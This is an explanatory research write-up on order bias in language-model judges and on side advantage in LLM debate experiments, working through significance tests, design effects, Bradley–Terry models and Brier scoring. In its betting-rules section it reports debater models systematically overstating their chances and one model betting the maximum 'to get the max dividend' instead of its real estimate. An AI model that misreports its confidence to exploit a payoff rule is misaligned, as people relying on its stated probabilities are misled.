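Researchers still find reading-order effects in newer models, mostly by having the models compare two answers to the same request. Neither answer replies to the other, so the experimenter can swap them without making the text incoherent. A judge that ignores the order will prefer the same answer in both orders, so the answer shown first should win exactly half of the comparisons.

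*Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far 21 judge models departed from picking the answer listed first half the time on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for chatbots. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.2 percentage points. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, was off by 19.2, so answers in one of the two positions won about 69% of its comparisons. Larger models and models that reason before answering generally did better, but not always. Gemini 3.1 Pro was off by 3.8 points, and GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 exceeded the 5-point limit that the researchers had predicted for them.

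Judges also differ in which position they prefer. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested three models on summaries of texts and examined the cases where swapping the summaries affected the verdict. Of Claude Haiku 4.5's 908 such cases, it chose whichever summary came second both times in 794 and whichever came first both times in only one. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second summary, by 273 cases to 27. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had far fewer order-dependent cases and favoured the second summary only slightly.

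GPT-4o-mini leaned the other way in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), where it preferred the first of two responses on 21 of 29 questions. The sample is small, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time. The material or the wording of the prompt probably explains the difference between the studies, so researchers can't measure a model's preference once and correct for it everywhere.

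An average near zero can also hide order effects, because a judge may favour the first text on some questions and the second on others. GPT-4.1-mini, the other judge in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, preferred the first response on 17 of the 29 questions, which is not significantly different from half. Yet both judges showed a significant order effect on 24 of the 29.

According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a judge's preference for a text's place on the page is strongest when the two texts are close in quality. This is a problem for research on side advantage, which tries to use equally skilled debaters. Two copies of the same model will often produce arguments of similar quality, so this preference can decide the result.

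### Why the findings point in opposite directions

Claude 3.5 Haiku and the human judges disagreed partly because the debates they judged had different rules. Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the second speaker in debates where she could read and answer her opponent's latest speech, while the human judges favoured the first speaker in debates where neither side could respond to the other. Both results could be correct, since a second speaker who can't respond is less able to counter a good first impression.

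GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Haiku both favoured the side that spoke last. On the detective stories, people and models showed opposite order preferences after reading the same texts. One possible explanation is that people settle on an account of the crime early and fit later evidence into it, whereas a model has the whole transcript available when it answers. However, models also differ from one another in which position they prefer.

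Whether the speakers can change their minds also matters. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) studied groups of three models, one strong and two copies of a weaker one, that discussed multiple-choice questions over four rounds and then voted, with no separate judge. When the strong and weak models had given different answers alone and the group adopted one of the two, it chose the strong model's answer 80% of the time if the strong model spoke first and 59% of the time if it spoke last. Overall accuracy was 68.8% with the strong model first and 66.4% with it last.

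The first speaker has this advantage partly because later speakers give way. When the strong model spoke last, it had already heard from two weaker models, which might agree with each other. When Xu and colleagues told it to be less agreeable, its share rose from 59% to 68%, recovering almost half of the loss. Carro and colleagues instructed debaters in their 2025 debates not to concede or change position, so the first speaker could win over only the judge.

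Speaking early and appearing early on the page can have opposite effects in the same kind of discussion. Xu and colleagues mention another 2026 experiment, by Zhang and colleagues, in which models read opinions that other models had written independently. Opinions that appeared later in the text had more influence. Speaking first helps in a discussion because it changes what everyone else says, which can't happen when the opinions are already written.

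Whether the order helps or hurts the proposition, which usually speaks first, therefore depends on the format and the judge. If the debaters take turns and a model like Claude 3.5 Haiku judges, speaking first probably adds to any handicap from the burden of proof. If they write simultaneously and human judges read the proposition's text first, the order might offset some of that handicap.

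## Testing whether a side has an advantage

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *Two LLMs Debate, Both Are Certain They've Won*, describe the experiment with language models in which the opposition won 43 of 60 debates. Ten models debated each other on six motions over three rounds, and in each round they stated their chance of winning after writing their speech. A jury of language models then picked the winner. To find out whether chance could explain the opposition's lead, we start from a null hypothesis: each side is equally likely to win each debate, as if a fair coin decided it. Sixty tosses of a fair coin give 30 heads on average, with a standard deviation of √(60 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 3.87. The opposition won 13 debates more than that average, so

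*z* = 13 / 3.87 ≈ 3.36.

In 60 flips of a fair coin, the number of heads would differ from 30 by at least 13 in only about one experiment in a thousand. This probability, about 0.001, is the exact two-sided p-value. Researchers usually reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05.

The p-value doesn't show how large the advantage is. The 95% Wilson interval, which contains every win rate that a *z* test of this kind would not reject, runs from about 59% to 81%. The opposition's side advantage could therefore be as small as 9 percentage points or as large as 31. (Unless a named source accompanies them, the p-values, intervals and sample sizes in this section are calculations made here from published counts.)

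### What counts as one observation

One debater's win is the other's loss, so the 60 debates provide 60 results, not 120. Comparing the opposition's 43 wins in 60 with the proposition's 17 wins in 60 as if they were separate samples would count every debate twice. This would overstate the certainty of the result, giving a *z* of 4.75 and a p-value of about two in a million.

Six language-model judges voted on each debate, which makes 360 votes, but the votes aren't independent. Prasad and Nguyen report 23 unanimous verdicts, 11 with one dissenting judge, 19 with two, and 7 ties. Two judges picked at random therefore agreed about 70% of the time, compared with 50% if each had tossed a coin. The judges had read the same speeches, so the proposition could lose all six votes because of one poor speech.

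Statisticians correct for this kind of overlap with the design effect. If observations come in groups of *m*, the variance of their average is larger than it would be for independent observations by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the intraclass correlation. It is 0 when members of a group are no more alike than members of different groups, and 1 when all members of a group are identical. If the sides were equal, 70% agreement would correspond to a ρ of 0.4, so the design effect for six votes would be 1 + 5 × 0.4 = 3. The 360 votes would then be worth about 120 independent ones. Extra judges make each verdict more reliable, but they can't show what would have happened in a debate that nobody held.

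### Tied juries

Three judges voted for each side in seven of the 60 debates. Each judge also gave a confidence score, and the side with the higher total won. Judges were instructed to score even a narrow win at 51 or more. Four judges who followed this instruction would give their side at least 204 points, more than the remaining two could give the other side. The scores could therefore decide the winner only in the seven tied debates.

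If all seven ties went to the opposition and we reverse them, the opposition is left with 36 wins in 60 and the p-value rises to about 0.16. Reversing five would be enough to raise it above 0.05.

That is a worst case, and nothing suggests that the confidence scores picked the wrong side every time. Leaving out the ties is more reasonable. If the opposition had won all of them, removing them would leave it with 36 wins in 53 debates (p-value about 0.013). If the proposition had won them all, the opposition would have 43 wins in 53, which is stronger evidence than the original result. The opposition therefore leads with or without the ties, but they affect the size of its lead.

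A statistical model can also treat a tie as a third outcome. *Comparing probabilistic predictive models applied to football* (2017) does this for drawn matches by adding a parameter that makes draws most likely between evenly matched teams. The same model, applied to debate, would estimate the side advantage without a tie-break.

### Debates that share a motion

The 60 debates covered only six motions. If a motion favoured the opposition, it would have done so in every debate on that motion, so the results of those debates aren't fully independent. The design effect applies again, with motions as the groups. The table assumes ten debates on each motion.

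| Intraclass correlation ρ | Design effect | Equivalent number of independent debates | p-value | p-value allowing for only six motions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 60 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| 0.03 | 1.27 | 47 | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 32 | 0.015 | 0.06 |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 16 | 0.08 | 0.14 |

The last column uses a more conservative *t* distribution with five degrees of freedom, because six motions give only a rough estimate of how much motions vary.

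The conclusion therefore depends on ρ. When wins are split about evenly overall, a ρ of 0.1 means that the opposition's chance of winning varies between motions with a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, and a ρ of 0.3 means about 27 points. Results from human tournaments suggest values at the lower end. After allowing for chance, results on the nine motions at the 2023 world championships varied by about 8 points, which corresponds to a ρ of roughly 0.03. In Penn APDA's *Motion Statistics* (2025), from an American parliamentary tournament, the opposition won 25 of 32 debates on one motion, and 11 of 32, 19 of 32 and 17 of 31 on three others. These results give a ρ of about 0.1, though four motions are too few for a precise estimate.

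Prasad and Nguyen also say that the opposition's advantage persisted across topics, which is evidence against a high ρ. Their experiment therefore provides fairly good evidence of an opposition advantage, but much weaker evidence than a p-value of 0.001 implies.

Even a small correlation between verdicts matters when groups are large. In the detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues, each of the four stories had about 92 judges. Treating their verdicts as independent gives a *z* of about 4.3 for the effect of speaking order on accuracy. If ρ between verdicts on the same story is 0.05, the design effect is 5.6 and *z* falls to 1.8.

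### Side-swapped pairs

A better experiment runs each debate twice, with the same debaters and motion but the sides swapped. If the opposition wins both debates, each debater has won once, so a difference in skill can't easily explain the result. If the same debater wins both, skill is the more likely explanation. A single pair of debates proves little, because even with equal debaters and a fair motion, the same side would win both debates half the time. The evidence comes from comparing how often each side wins both debates across many pairs.

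The exact test, a form of McNemar's test, uses only the pairs in which one side won both debates. If neither side has an advantage, each of these pairs is equally likely to go to the proposition or the opposition. Suppose a researcher runs 30 pairs. The same debater wins both debates in 20 of them, the opposition wins both in nine, and the proposition wins both in one. The p-value is the chance that a fair coin tossed ten times gives a split of 9 to 1 or worse:

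2 × (10 + 1) / 2¹⁰ ≈ 0.02.

The opposition won 38 of the 60 debates in this example. A test that ignores the pairing gives a p-value just above 0.05, because it treats the large differences in skill as random variation in the sides' results.

Skill drops out of the paired test for a simple reason. Suppose debater X beats debater Y with odds of *k* to 1 when the sides are equal, and opposing multiplies a debater's odds by γ. X then wins as the opposition with odds of γ*k*, and Y wins as the opposition with odds of γ/*k*. Multiplying these gives the odds that the opposition wins both debates rather than the proposition:

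γ*k* × γ/*k* = γ².

The result doesn't depend on *k*. If the opposition wins 60% of debates between equals, γ is 1.5, and the opposition should get 69% of the double wins, or 2.25 for every one the proposition gets.

A simple win rate, by contrast, understates the side advantage when debaters are unequal. If the stronger debater would win 80% of debates on equal terms and γ is again 1.5, she wins 86% of her debates as the opposition, while the weaker debater wins 27% of his debates on that side. The opposition's average win rate is therefore 56%, compared with 60% between equal debaters. Mismatched debates reveal little about the sides because the stronger debater usually wins on either one.

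Debates in a pair are not independent, and an analysis has to account for this. In their 2025 experiment, Carro and colleagues held two debates on each of 145 questions and compared the second debater's wins with a binomial distribution for 290 independent debates. If the second debater tended to win both debates on some questions and neither on others, the 290 debates would contain less information than the test assumes. At worst, they would contain only as much information as 145 independent debates, and the share of wins needed for significance would rise from 56% to 58%.

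A motion can still favor one side when the debaters swap sides and debate it again. If the opposition wins both debates about a common currency, opposing may be easier in general, or only on that motion. Thirty pairs of debates on thirty motions are therefore more informative about a general advantage than thirty pairs on six motions.

Prasad and Nguyen also ran 180 self-debates to study confidence, but their juries judged only the 60 debates between different models. Verdicts on the self-debates would have provided a larger test of whether one side has an advantage, with no need for models to swap sides.

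### A model with separate terms

Side-swapped pairs deal with skill, but a researcher may also want to measure the effects of speaking order and motion. A regression model can estimate several effects at once:

logit P(proposition wins) = *a* + *bx* + (*s*₁ − *s*₂) + *u*.

The logit of a probability P is the natural logarithm of the odds, P/(1 − P). It is zero at 50%, positive above and negative below. The term *a* is the effect of being the proposition, and *b* is the effect of speaking first. The variable *x* is 1 when the proposition speaks first and −1 when it speaks second. The skills of the proposition and the opposition are *s*₁ and *s*₂, and *u* is how much more this motion helps the proposition than the average motion does.

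Without *bx* and *u*, this is the Bradley–Terry model with a home advantage. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model estimates the strengths of teams from who beat whom, and the extended version adds a constant for playing at home. In the form that *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* credits to Davidson and Beaver (1977), the home team *i* beats the visitors *j* with probability

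γπᵢ / (γπᵢ + πⱼ),

where πᵢ and πⱼ are the teams' strengths and γ is the home advantage. In a debate, the opposition can take the place of the home team. If the debaters were equally skilled, 43 wins to 17 would give a γ of about 2.5. A debater who would win 80% of the time on equal terms would then win 91% as the opposition and 61% as the proposition. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) extends the model to other influences on the result, so a term for speaking order fits in naturally.

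No model can separate effects that always occur together. If the proposition speaks first in every debate, *x* is always 1, and the data determine only the sum *a* + *b*. The proposition's 17 wins in 60 correspond to a logit of about −0.93. In a format with a fixed speaking order, any side effect and order effect that add up to −0.93 would fit this result equally well. The side effect could be −0.93 with no order effect, the order effect could be −0.93 with no side effect, or an order effect of +0.57 could partly offset a side effect of −1.5.

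Prasad and Nguyen's debaters wrote simultaneously, which rules out a speaking-order effect but not a reading-order or label effect. The instructions to judges list the proposition's speech before the opposition's in each round, while the verdict form names the opposition first. If the transcripts always followed the order in the instructions, the 71.7% includes any preference the judges had for the speech they read first or second, as well as any preference for one of the two labels.

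When both sides write at once, researchers can separate the effects of reading order and labels without running new debates. They can show a judge the same transcript four times, once for each combination of order and labels. Any change in the verdict must then come from the presentation or from the judge's inconsistency. The analysis has to group the four verdicts because they come from one debate. Testing speaking order requires new debates, because debaters who hear each other will say different things when the order changes.

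Public Forum, an American school format, does vary speaking order separately from side. According to the National Speech & Debate Association's *Competition Events Guide* (2017), the team that wins a coin toss chooses either its side or its speaking order, and the other team makes the remaining choice. The opposition can therefore speak first. But because teams choose, the order may depend on which side the motion favours. Rostrum's *The Other Side of the Coin (Flip)* (2012) describes teams competing to speak second. If a motion favours the opposition, for example, teams that win the toss might choose to oppose, and their opponents might take the second speech to compensate. Second speakers would then lose more often because they had the harder side, and speaking second would look less useful than it is. A model can correct for this if it has a separate side effect for each motion and both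 orders occur on each motion. An experimenter can avoid the problem by assigning the order at random.

In Australian football, a team can be the official home team at a ground outside its own state, as *An analysis of factors impacting team strengths in the Australian Football League* (2024) notes. Such matches similarly make it possible to distinguish being called the home team from playing at home.

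The skill term also can't be separated from the opposition's advantage if the strongest debaters always oppose. Prasad and Nguyen largely avoided this problem by having every model argue each side about equally often. Eight of the ten models had six debates on each side, and the other two were off by one.

Some debaters may be better at attacking than defending, but a separate side effect for each one would be hard to estimate from 60 debates. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* shows how to include such effects by treating a team at home and the same team away as separate competitors. For ten models, that means 19 free parameters. A model that won all its debates as the opposition would also get an infinite estimate of its strength on that side. If every model had a 71.7% chance of winning each of six debates as the opposition, the chance of this happening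 to at least one of the ten would be about three in four.

A Bayesian model avoids infinite estimates by combining the results with a prior, a range of values that the researcher considers plausible beforehand. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) describes software that fits such models with a home advantage. When there are few debates, the prior strongly affects the estimate, so researchers should report how the estimate changes under a different prior.

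### Motions and judges as samples

A researcher can treat the motion effects as fixed, with a separate estimate for each motion, or as random, with the motions treated as a sample from a larger set. Fixed effects are enough if a tournament's organisers want to know which side did better on their nine motions. To find out whether propositions are at a disadvantage in general, a researcher should use random effects, because another set of motions might have produced a different average. A model with random effects estimates how much motions vary and widens the interval for the side effect accordingly.

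Judges need the same treatment when each decides many debates and the conclusion is meant to apply to other judges. Before the main experiment, Prasad and Nguyen tried several models as judges on six sample debates, and some consistently favoured one side. Their final jury, two copies each of three models, judged all 60 debates. If these three models shared a preference for the opposition, it affected every debate, and running more debates with the same jury would not reveal it. Three models are also too few to estimate how much judges vary, so the result is best taken as a finding about this jury.

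Prasad and Nguyen also mention that their judges sometimes gave identical debates different verdicts. Random errors like these affect both sides equally, so they can't create an advantage for one side, but they do pull the win rate towards 50%. If one verdict in ten were wrong at random, an opposition that deserved to win 77% of debates would appear to win about 72%.

Studies of human debate already use models of this kind for other questions. Victory Briefs' *New Evidence on Gender Disparities in Competitive High School Lincoln-Douglas Debate* tested whether girls win less often than boys, using results from 89 tournaments. One of its models compares each debater's results under male and female judges across many rounds, so that fixed traits such as talent cancel out. The same method could compare a debater's results as the proposition with her results as the opposition.

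The study also found that the gender gap was 5.7 percentage points in the first two rounds, when pairings are random, and about half that in later rounds, when tournaments pair debaters with similar records. A debater who loses early because of a biased judge then meets weaker opponents, which hides part of the bias. This pairing should distort estimates of side advantage much less, because debaters change sides during a tournament but usually face any prejudice about their gender in every round.

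### How many debates are enough

An experiment's power is its chance of finding a significant result when the advantage is real. Researchers often aim for 80% power with a test at the 5% level. If the opposition's true win rate is *p*, the number of independent debates required is approximately

*n* = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)))² / (*p* − 0.5)².

| True opposition win rate | Independent debates needed | Debates needed with ten per motion and ρ = 0.1 | Power with 60 independent debates |
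|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 1,488 | 8% |
| 60% | 194 | 369 | 25% |
| 70% | 47 | 90 | 84% |

Detecting a side advantage half as large takes roughly four times as many debates. An experiment with 60 debates is therefore too small to reliably detect a 5-point advantage, which is about the size of the opposition's lead at the 2023 world championships. If such an experiment finds no advantage, the sides may still be unequal enough to matter.

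Small experiments also exaggerate the effects they find. With 60 debates, the opposition needs at least 39 wins, or 65%, for a significant result. If its true win rate were 60%, every significant result in its favour would overstate the advantage. The 71.7% in Prasad and Nguyen's experiment may be too high for this reason, and anyone repeating it should plan for a smaller effect.

When the debaters are equally skilled, using side-swapped pairs barely reduces statistical power. Detecting a 60% win rate for one side takes about 97 pairs, or 194 debates, the same as without pairing. When the stronger debater would win 80% of debates if neither side had an advantage, the paired test needs about 300 debates, while a test of the simple win rate needs about 460.

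Adding debates on the same few motions soon stops helping. The equivalent number of independent debates cannot exceed the number of motions divided by ρ. With six motions and a ρ of 0.1, the limit is 60, however many debates the researcher runs. The same limit applies to Hennigan and Brouwer's UNLV dataset of college Lincoln-Douglas rounds. The format uses one topic for a whole season, so twelve years of rounds cover about twelve topics. Even with a ρ of 0.03, they would be worth at most about 400 independent debates for estimating a general side advantage. They could still show precisely which side did better on each topic.

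### Testing individual motions

Tournament organisers mostly want to know whether a particular motion was fair. Many use Tabbycat, a program that pairs teams, records results and tests motion balance. Tabbycat's *Standings Rules* gives the null hypothesis as the proposition and the opposition winning equally often on the motion. The program calculates a chi-squared statistic, which for two sides is the squared difference in wins divided by the number of debates. For the Penn motion that the proposition won seven times and the opposition 25 times, this is 18² / 32 ≈ 10.1. A fair motion would rarely produce a value that high.

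Tabbycat tests each motion at several significance levels, rather than the usual single level such as 5%, and reports the strictest one at which the motion fails. It labelled the 7–25 motion "imbalanced at 1% level", a 21–11 motion "imbalanced at 10% level" and a 13–19 motion "imbalanced at 50% level". Despite the label, the 13–19 result is hardly evidence of imbalance, because a fair motion would give a split at least that uneven more than a third of the time.

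Tabbycat runs the same test on vetoes, which can reveal a problem that doesn't show in the wins. In Diliman's *Motion Statistics* (2026), the proposition won two debates and lost five on a motion about the emphasis on credentials, a result Tabbycat labelled inconclusive. But propositions had vetoed the motion 17 times and oppositions only once, a split that failed the test at the 0.1% level.

Testing many motions creates false alarms. If a tournament tests 20 fair motions at the 5% level, the chance that at least one appears unbalanced is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, so a motion tested alongside 19 others would need a p-value below 0.0025 to count as unbalanced. Parlance's *Motion Statistics* (2025) includes a motion on investing in Indian local sports that the opposition won in all ten debates,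 with an exact p-value of 0.002. That result would remain significant after a correction for 25 tests. But a tournament that sets three motions in each of five rounds and tests both wins and vetoes runs 30 tests. The corrected level would then be 0.0017, which the result would narrowly miss.

Organisers can also test all the motions together. At Penn, the opposition won 72 of the 127 debates on the four motions (57%, p ≈ 0.13), which is weak evidence of a general advantage. A joint test of whether the four motions had the same win rate gives p ≈ 0.006, so their win rates almost certainly differed. One motion strongly favoured the opposition and another favoured the proposition, which the overall win rate does not show.

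Multiple testing also affects the opposition's 43 wins in 60, which were an incidental finding in Prasad and Nguyen's study of confidence. Researchers who look through their data for anything unusual are in effect running many tests, even if they calculate only one p-value. Correcting for 20 such tests would raise the p-value from 0.001 to about 0.02. If the analysis also allowed for the shared motions, with a ρ of 0.1, the result would no longer be significant. A new experiment that named the side advantage as its hypothesis in advance would not need the correction for multiple tests.

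## What a debater should expect once it knows its side

If the opposition wins about 70% of debates between equally skilled debaters, a debater who gets the proposition should expect to lose. Noticing this can mean knowing that propositions tend to lose, stating a lower chance of winning as the proposition than as the opposition, or lowering the stated chance during a debate that is going badly.

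A debater can say that propositions usually lose, bet low as the proposition, or revise a bet during the debate without doing the other two. Suppose debaters place confidence bets by estimating their chance of winning from 0 to 100. Anna tells a friend that propositions usually lose, but she bets 70 on herself whichever side she gets. Ben has never heard that propositions do worse. He bets 35 as the proposition because he can think of only one argument, and he still bets 35 after the opposition refutes it. Clara bets 70 on either side, then drops to 40 when her opponent shows that her main statistic is wrong.

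Asking debaters about debates they aren't in is one way to test what they know about a side, apart from what they think of themselves. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) asked debaters at four international tournaments how likely it was that a proposition team would come first in at least half of the other debates on the same motion. A debater's answer shouldn't depend on her opinion of her own skill or on the side she drew. She is estimating the chance of reaching that threshold, which can differ from the proposition's win rate. If the proposition has a 40% chance of winning each of 20 other debates, it has only a 24% chance of winning at least half of them.

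The more strongly an event in a debate predicts the result, the further a debater should move her bet. Under Bayes' rule, she multiplies her odds of winning by how often such events occur in won debates, divided by how often they occur in lost ones. Suppose Clara's chance of winning was really 42%, or odds of 0.72 to 1, and mistakes like hers are twice as common in lost debates. Her odds halve to 0.36 to 1, and her chance falls to 27%.

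A debater should raise its bet when it gets good news. But a debater who expects to be more confident by the end already has a reason to be more confident now, so over many debates the average closing bet should be about the same as the average opening bet. Prasad and Nguyen, whose debaters grew more confident on average, call this "anti-Bayesian" because opposing arguments should moderate extreme confidence. In some debates confidence should rise, since a weak reply is good news for the debater who reads it. But an average rise on both sides is still a mistake, because good news for one side is bad news for the other.

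### The argument that a self-debate is even

In one version of their experiment, Prasad and Nguyen told each model that it was debating a copy of itself and therefore had "exactly a 50% chance of winning". The argument is that two copies are equally skilled, equally skilled debaters have equal chances, and exactly one of them wins, so each must have a 50% chance.

Equally skilled debaters, like equally skilled chess players, have equal chances only if their sides are equal too. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) describes 10,000 games that AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself, played against itself at one second per move. White scored 51.8%, counting a draw as half a win. In torpedo chess, where pawns can advance two squares from anywhere on the board, White scored 56.8%. The same program played both colours, so a difference in skill can't explain White's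 lead.

The 50% figure is correct before the debaters know their sides. If a coin decides who proposes, and the proposition wins 28.3% of the time, each copy's chance is

½ × 28.3% + ½ × 71.7% = 50%.

The opposition won 71.7% of debates between different models. If the side advantage is the same when a model debates a copy of itself, a copy that knows it is the proposition has a 28.3% chance of winning. Prasad and Nguyen's debaters knew their side when they placed their first bet, because they had already written a speech for it. Yet in the same appendix that reports the 71.7% win rate, Prasad and Nguyen describe the chances in self-debates as "mathematically constrained to 50%". Without verdicts on the self-debates, nobody knows how large the side advantage was in them.

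Telling a model that its chance of winning is exactly 50% also makes it harder to see whether the model would have accounted for its side. A model that accepts this will bet 50 on either side, as o3-mini did in all twelve of its opening bets. The ten models averaged 50.0 under this instruction, which Prasad and Nguyen call "precise calibration". If the true chances were 28.3% for the proposition and 71.7% for the opposition, a bet of 50 would be almost 22 points too high for the proposition and almost 22 points too low for the opposition. These errors cancel in the average, so calibration has to be checked separately for each side.

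### What stays true on unequal sides

One debater's win is the other's loss, so their chances of winning add up to 100% and average 50%, however unequal the sides. Prasad and Nguyen's main finding, that the models overestimated their chances on average, therefore holds whatever the side advantage was. In the debates between different models, the average opening bet was 72.9, with 60 bets from each side, which is about 23 points too high. But a single bet shouldn't be judged against 50, because a bet of 72 from an opposition debater could be exactly right.

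Two bets above 75 in the same debate can't both be correct estimates from the same information, but the debaters' information differed slightly. When a debater placed a bet, it had all the speeches from earlier rounds and its own latest speech, but not its opponent's. Two reasonable debaters who have each just written an excellent speech could both be confident, so one such debate doesn't prove that either reasoned badly.

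It can't happen very often if their bets are well calibrated, though. Suppose the proposition bets above 75 in a share *a* of debates and the opposition does so in a share *b*, and that each wins at least 75% of the debates where it bets that high. These wins come from different debates, so 0.75*a* + 0.75*b* can't exceed 1, which means that *a* + *b* can't exceed 4/3. Whenever both debaters bet above 75, one of them loses. Since confident debaters lose at most a quarter of the time, this can happen in at most

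(*a* + *b*)/4 ≤ 1/3

of all debates. The limit holds for any side advantage and for any difference in what the debaters know. Both debaters finished above 75 in 61.7% of Prasad and Nguyen's debates between different models, so their bets would be incoherent even if the opposition had a large advantage.

### The ideal bet for each side

A debater's ideal bet depends on both its skill and its side. The two combine most simply on the log-odds scale, where a fixed side effect shifts every debater by the same amount. If *s* is a debater's chance of beating this opponent on equal terms, and the opposition wins 71.7% of debates between equals, then

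logit(bet) = logit(*s*) − 0.93 as the proposition,

logit(bet) = logit(*s*) + 0.93 as the opposition.

Suppose a debater would win 65% of the time on equal terms, which is a logit of 0.62. As the proposition, its logit is 0.62 − 0.93 = −0.31, a 42% chance of winning, so it should expect to lose even though it is the better debater. As the opposition, its logit is 0.62 + 0.93 = 1.55, an 82% chance of winning.

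| Chance on equal terms | Ideal bet as proposition | Ideal bet as opposition | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9 | 39 | 24 |
| 35% | 18 | 58 | 38 |
| 50% | 28 | 72 | 50 |
| 65% | 42 | 82 | 62 |
| 80% | 61 | 91 | 76 |

When a 65% debater meets its 35% opponent, their ideal bets add up to 100 whichever side each takes. The bets are 42 and 58 if the stronger debater is the proposition, and 82 and 18 if it is the opposition. Adding or subtracting 21.7 percentage points would give similar answers for evenly matched debaters, but the result can exceed 100% for strong ones. A debater with an 85% chance on equal terms would have a 107% chance as the opposition, while the log-odds method gives 93%.

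These bets are only as reliable as the estimate of the side advantage. The 95% interval for the opposition's win rate runs from about 59% to 81%, even before allowing for the small number of motions. Over that range, the ideal bet for the 65% debater when arguing the proposition falls from 56 to 30, so the evidence doesn't settle whether that debater should expect to win or lose.

### Scoring a bet

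To compare bets with results, researchers often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated chance and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so lower scores are better. A debater who says 73% scores 0.07 after a win and 0.53 after a loss. If the true chance is *p* and the debater states *r*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)².

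The term *p*(1 − *p*) comes from the uncertainty of the result, and the debater can't reduce it. The term (*r* − *p*)² is the penalty for stating a chance other than the true one. If a proposition debater's true chance of winning is 28%, its expected score is about 0.40 if it says 73%, 0.25 if it says 50% and 0.20 if it says 28%.

About three quarters of the improvement from 0.40 to 0.20 comes from lowering the bet from 73% to 50%, which a debater can do without knowing its side. The rest comes from taking the side into account. For an equally skilled opposition debater, a bet of 73% would already be almost ideal, with an expected score of 0.20.

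The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the probability it believes. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) sums this up as "honesty is the best policy". The logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, is also strictly proper but penalizes extreme errors more. A debater who gives itself a 100% chance of winning and then loses gets a Brier score of 1 and an infinite logarithmic score. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) describes using such rules both to judge forecasts and to get people to reveal their opinions.

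### Why the printed betting rules don't reward honesty

The betting rules in Prasad and Nguyen's appendix work differently. Each debater starts with 100 tokens. The winner takes the loser's bet and also receives the amount it bet itself. The rules don't make clear whether the winner is getting its own bet back or receiving that amount again as a prize.

Let *p* be the debater's chance of winning, *b* its own bet and *o* its opponent's bet. If the winner only gets its own bet back, the expected gain is

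*po* − (1 − *p*)*b*.

A larger bet can only reduce this amount, because the debater wins its opponent's tokens whatever it bet itself. The best bet is zero unless the debater is certain to win. If the winner also receives a prize equal to its own bet, the expected gain is

*po* + (2*p* − 1)*b*.

The best bet is then 100 for any chance above 50%, whether 51% or 99%, and zero for any chance below it. This is because the payoff is linear in the bet under both readings. The Brier score avoids this because its squared term makes the penalty grow faster the further a bet moves from the true chance.

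The rules appear in the instructions for another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which compared the debaters' private reasoning with their bets. Gemini was told that the debaters had played by these rules and that rational bets should roughly match the chance of winning. The second claim is wrong under either reading. It is less clear what the debaters knew about the payoff. Prasad and Nguyen asked them to think of their bets as dollar amounts, but the debater prompts printed in the appendix don't include the token rules.

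At least one debater reasoned about a payoff. As the opposition in a self-debate, it wrote that its side was slightly stronger and that its copy would certainly bet a high amount too. It concluded that it should bet the maximum "to get the max dividend". If the winner receives a prize equal to its own bet, this is the best choice for any debater that considers itself the favourite. The debater had noticed a difference between the sides, but a bet of 100 would greatly overstate the difference it saw. Such cases may be uncommon, since Gemini 2.0 Flash judged that between 83% and 94% of bets matched the debaters' private reasoning, depending on the version of the experiment.

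Schwardmann and colleagues paid their human debaters by a proper rule. A debater who stated a chance *r* from 0 to 100 received a lottery ticket that won a fixed prize with probability

1 − (*R* − *r*/100)²,

where *R* was 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Paying in lottery tickets means that, in theory, cautious people and gamblers have the same reason to be honest, because both want the best chance of the prize. Economists still disagree about whether it works that way in practice.

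Even in theory, debaters have only a weak incentive to report their exact beliefs. A debater who believes the chance is 40% has a 76% chance of winning the prize if she says 40% and a 72% chance if she says 60%. The prize at the first two tournaments was €30, so saying 60% would cost her €1.20 on average if the researchers picked that answer for payment, and they picked only one answer per debater.

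### Whether a debater could know the odds

A debater can bet 28 as the proposition only if it can find out that propositions win 28% of the time. Prasad and Nguyen's debaters placed every bet before the jury reached a verdict, and the prompts in the appendix contain no results from earlier debates. The motions also stated burdens of proof for both sides, to make them fair. A debater that relied on the stated rules had some reason to expect equal chances.

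The burden of proof gives a debater a general reason to expect trouble as the proposition, but in most of the human tournaments examined earlier, the opposition's lead was small or absent. A debater that knew this might therefore have bet 45 as the proposition against an equal opponent, for an expected Brier score of 0.23. It would have needed information about this format and this jury to bet 28.

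Even a reliable human record might not carry over to models. According to *Fairer Chess* (2021), White wins about twice as often as Black in top-level human play, but almost six times as often in AlphaZero's games. A debater may also be able to tell from the wording that a particular motion is hard to defend, as human teams sometimes do when they veto motions. That can justify a low bet even if the debater doesn't know how propositions do in general.

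A debater needs many debates to learn from its results, and most of the models had only six on each side. Even if the sides were equal, a debater would lose at least four of six debates as the proposition about a third of the time, so such a record should hardly change its bets. Showing a model the results of all 60 debates would help much more, but it would then be learning what this particular jury tends to decide.

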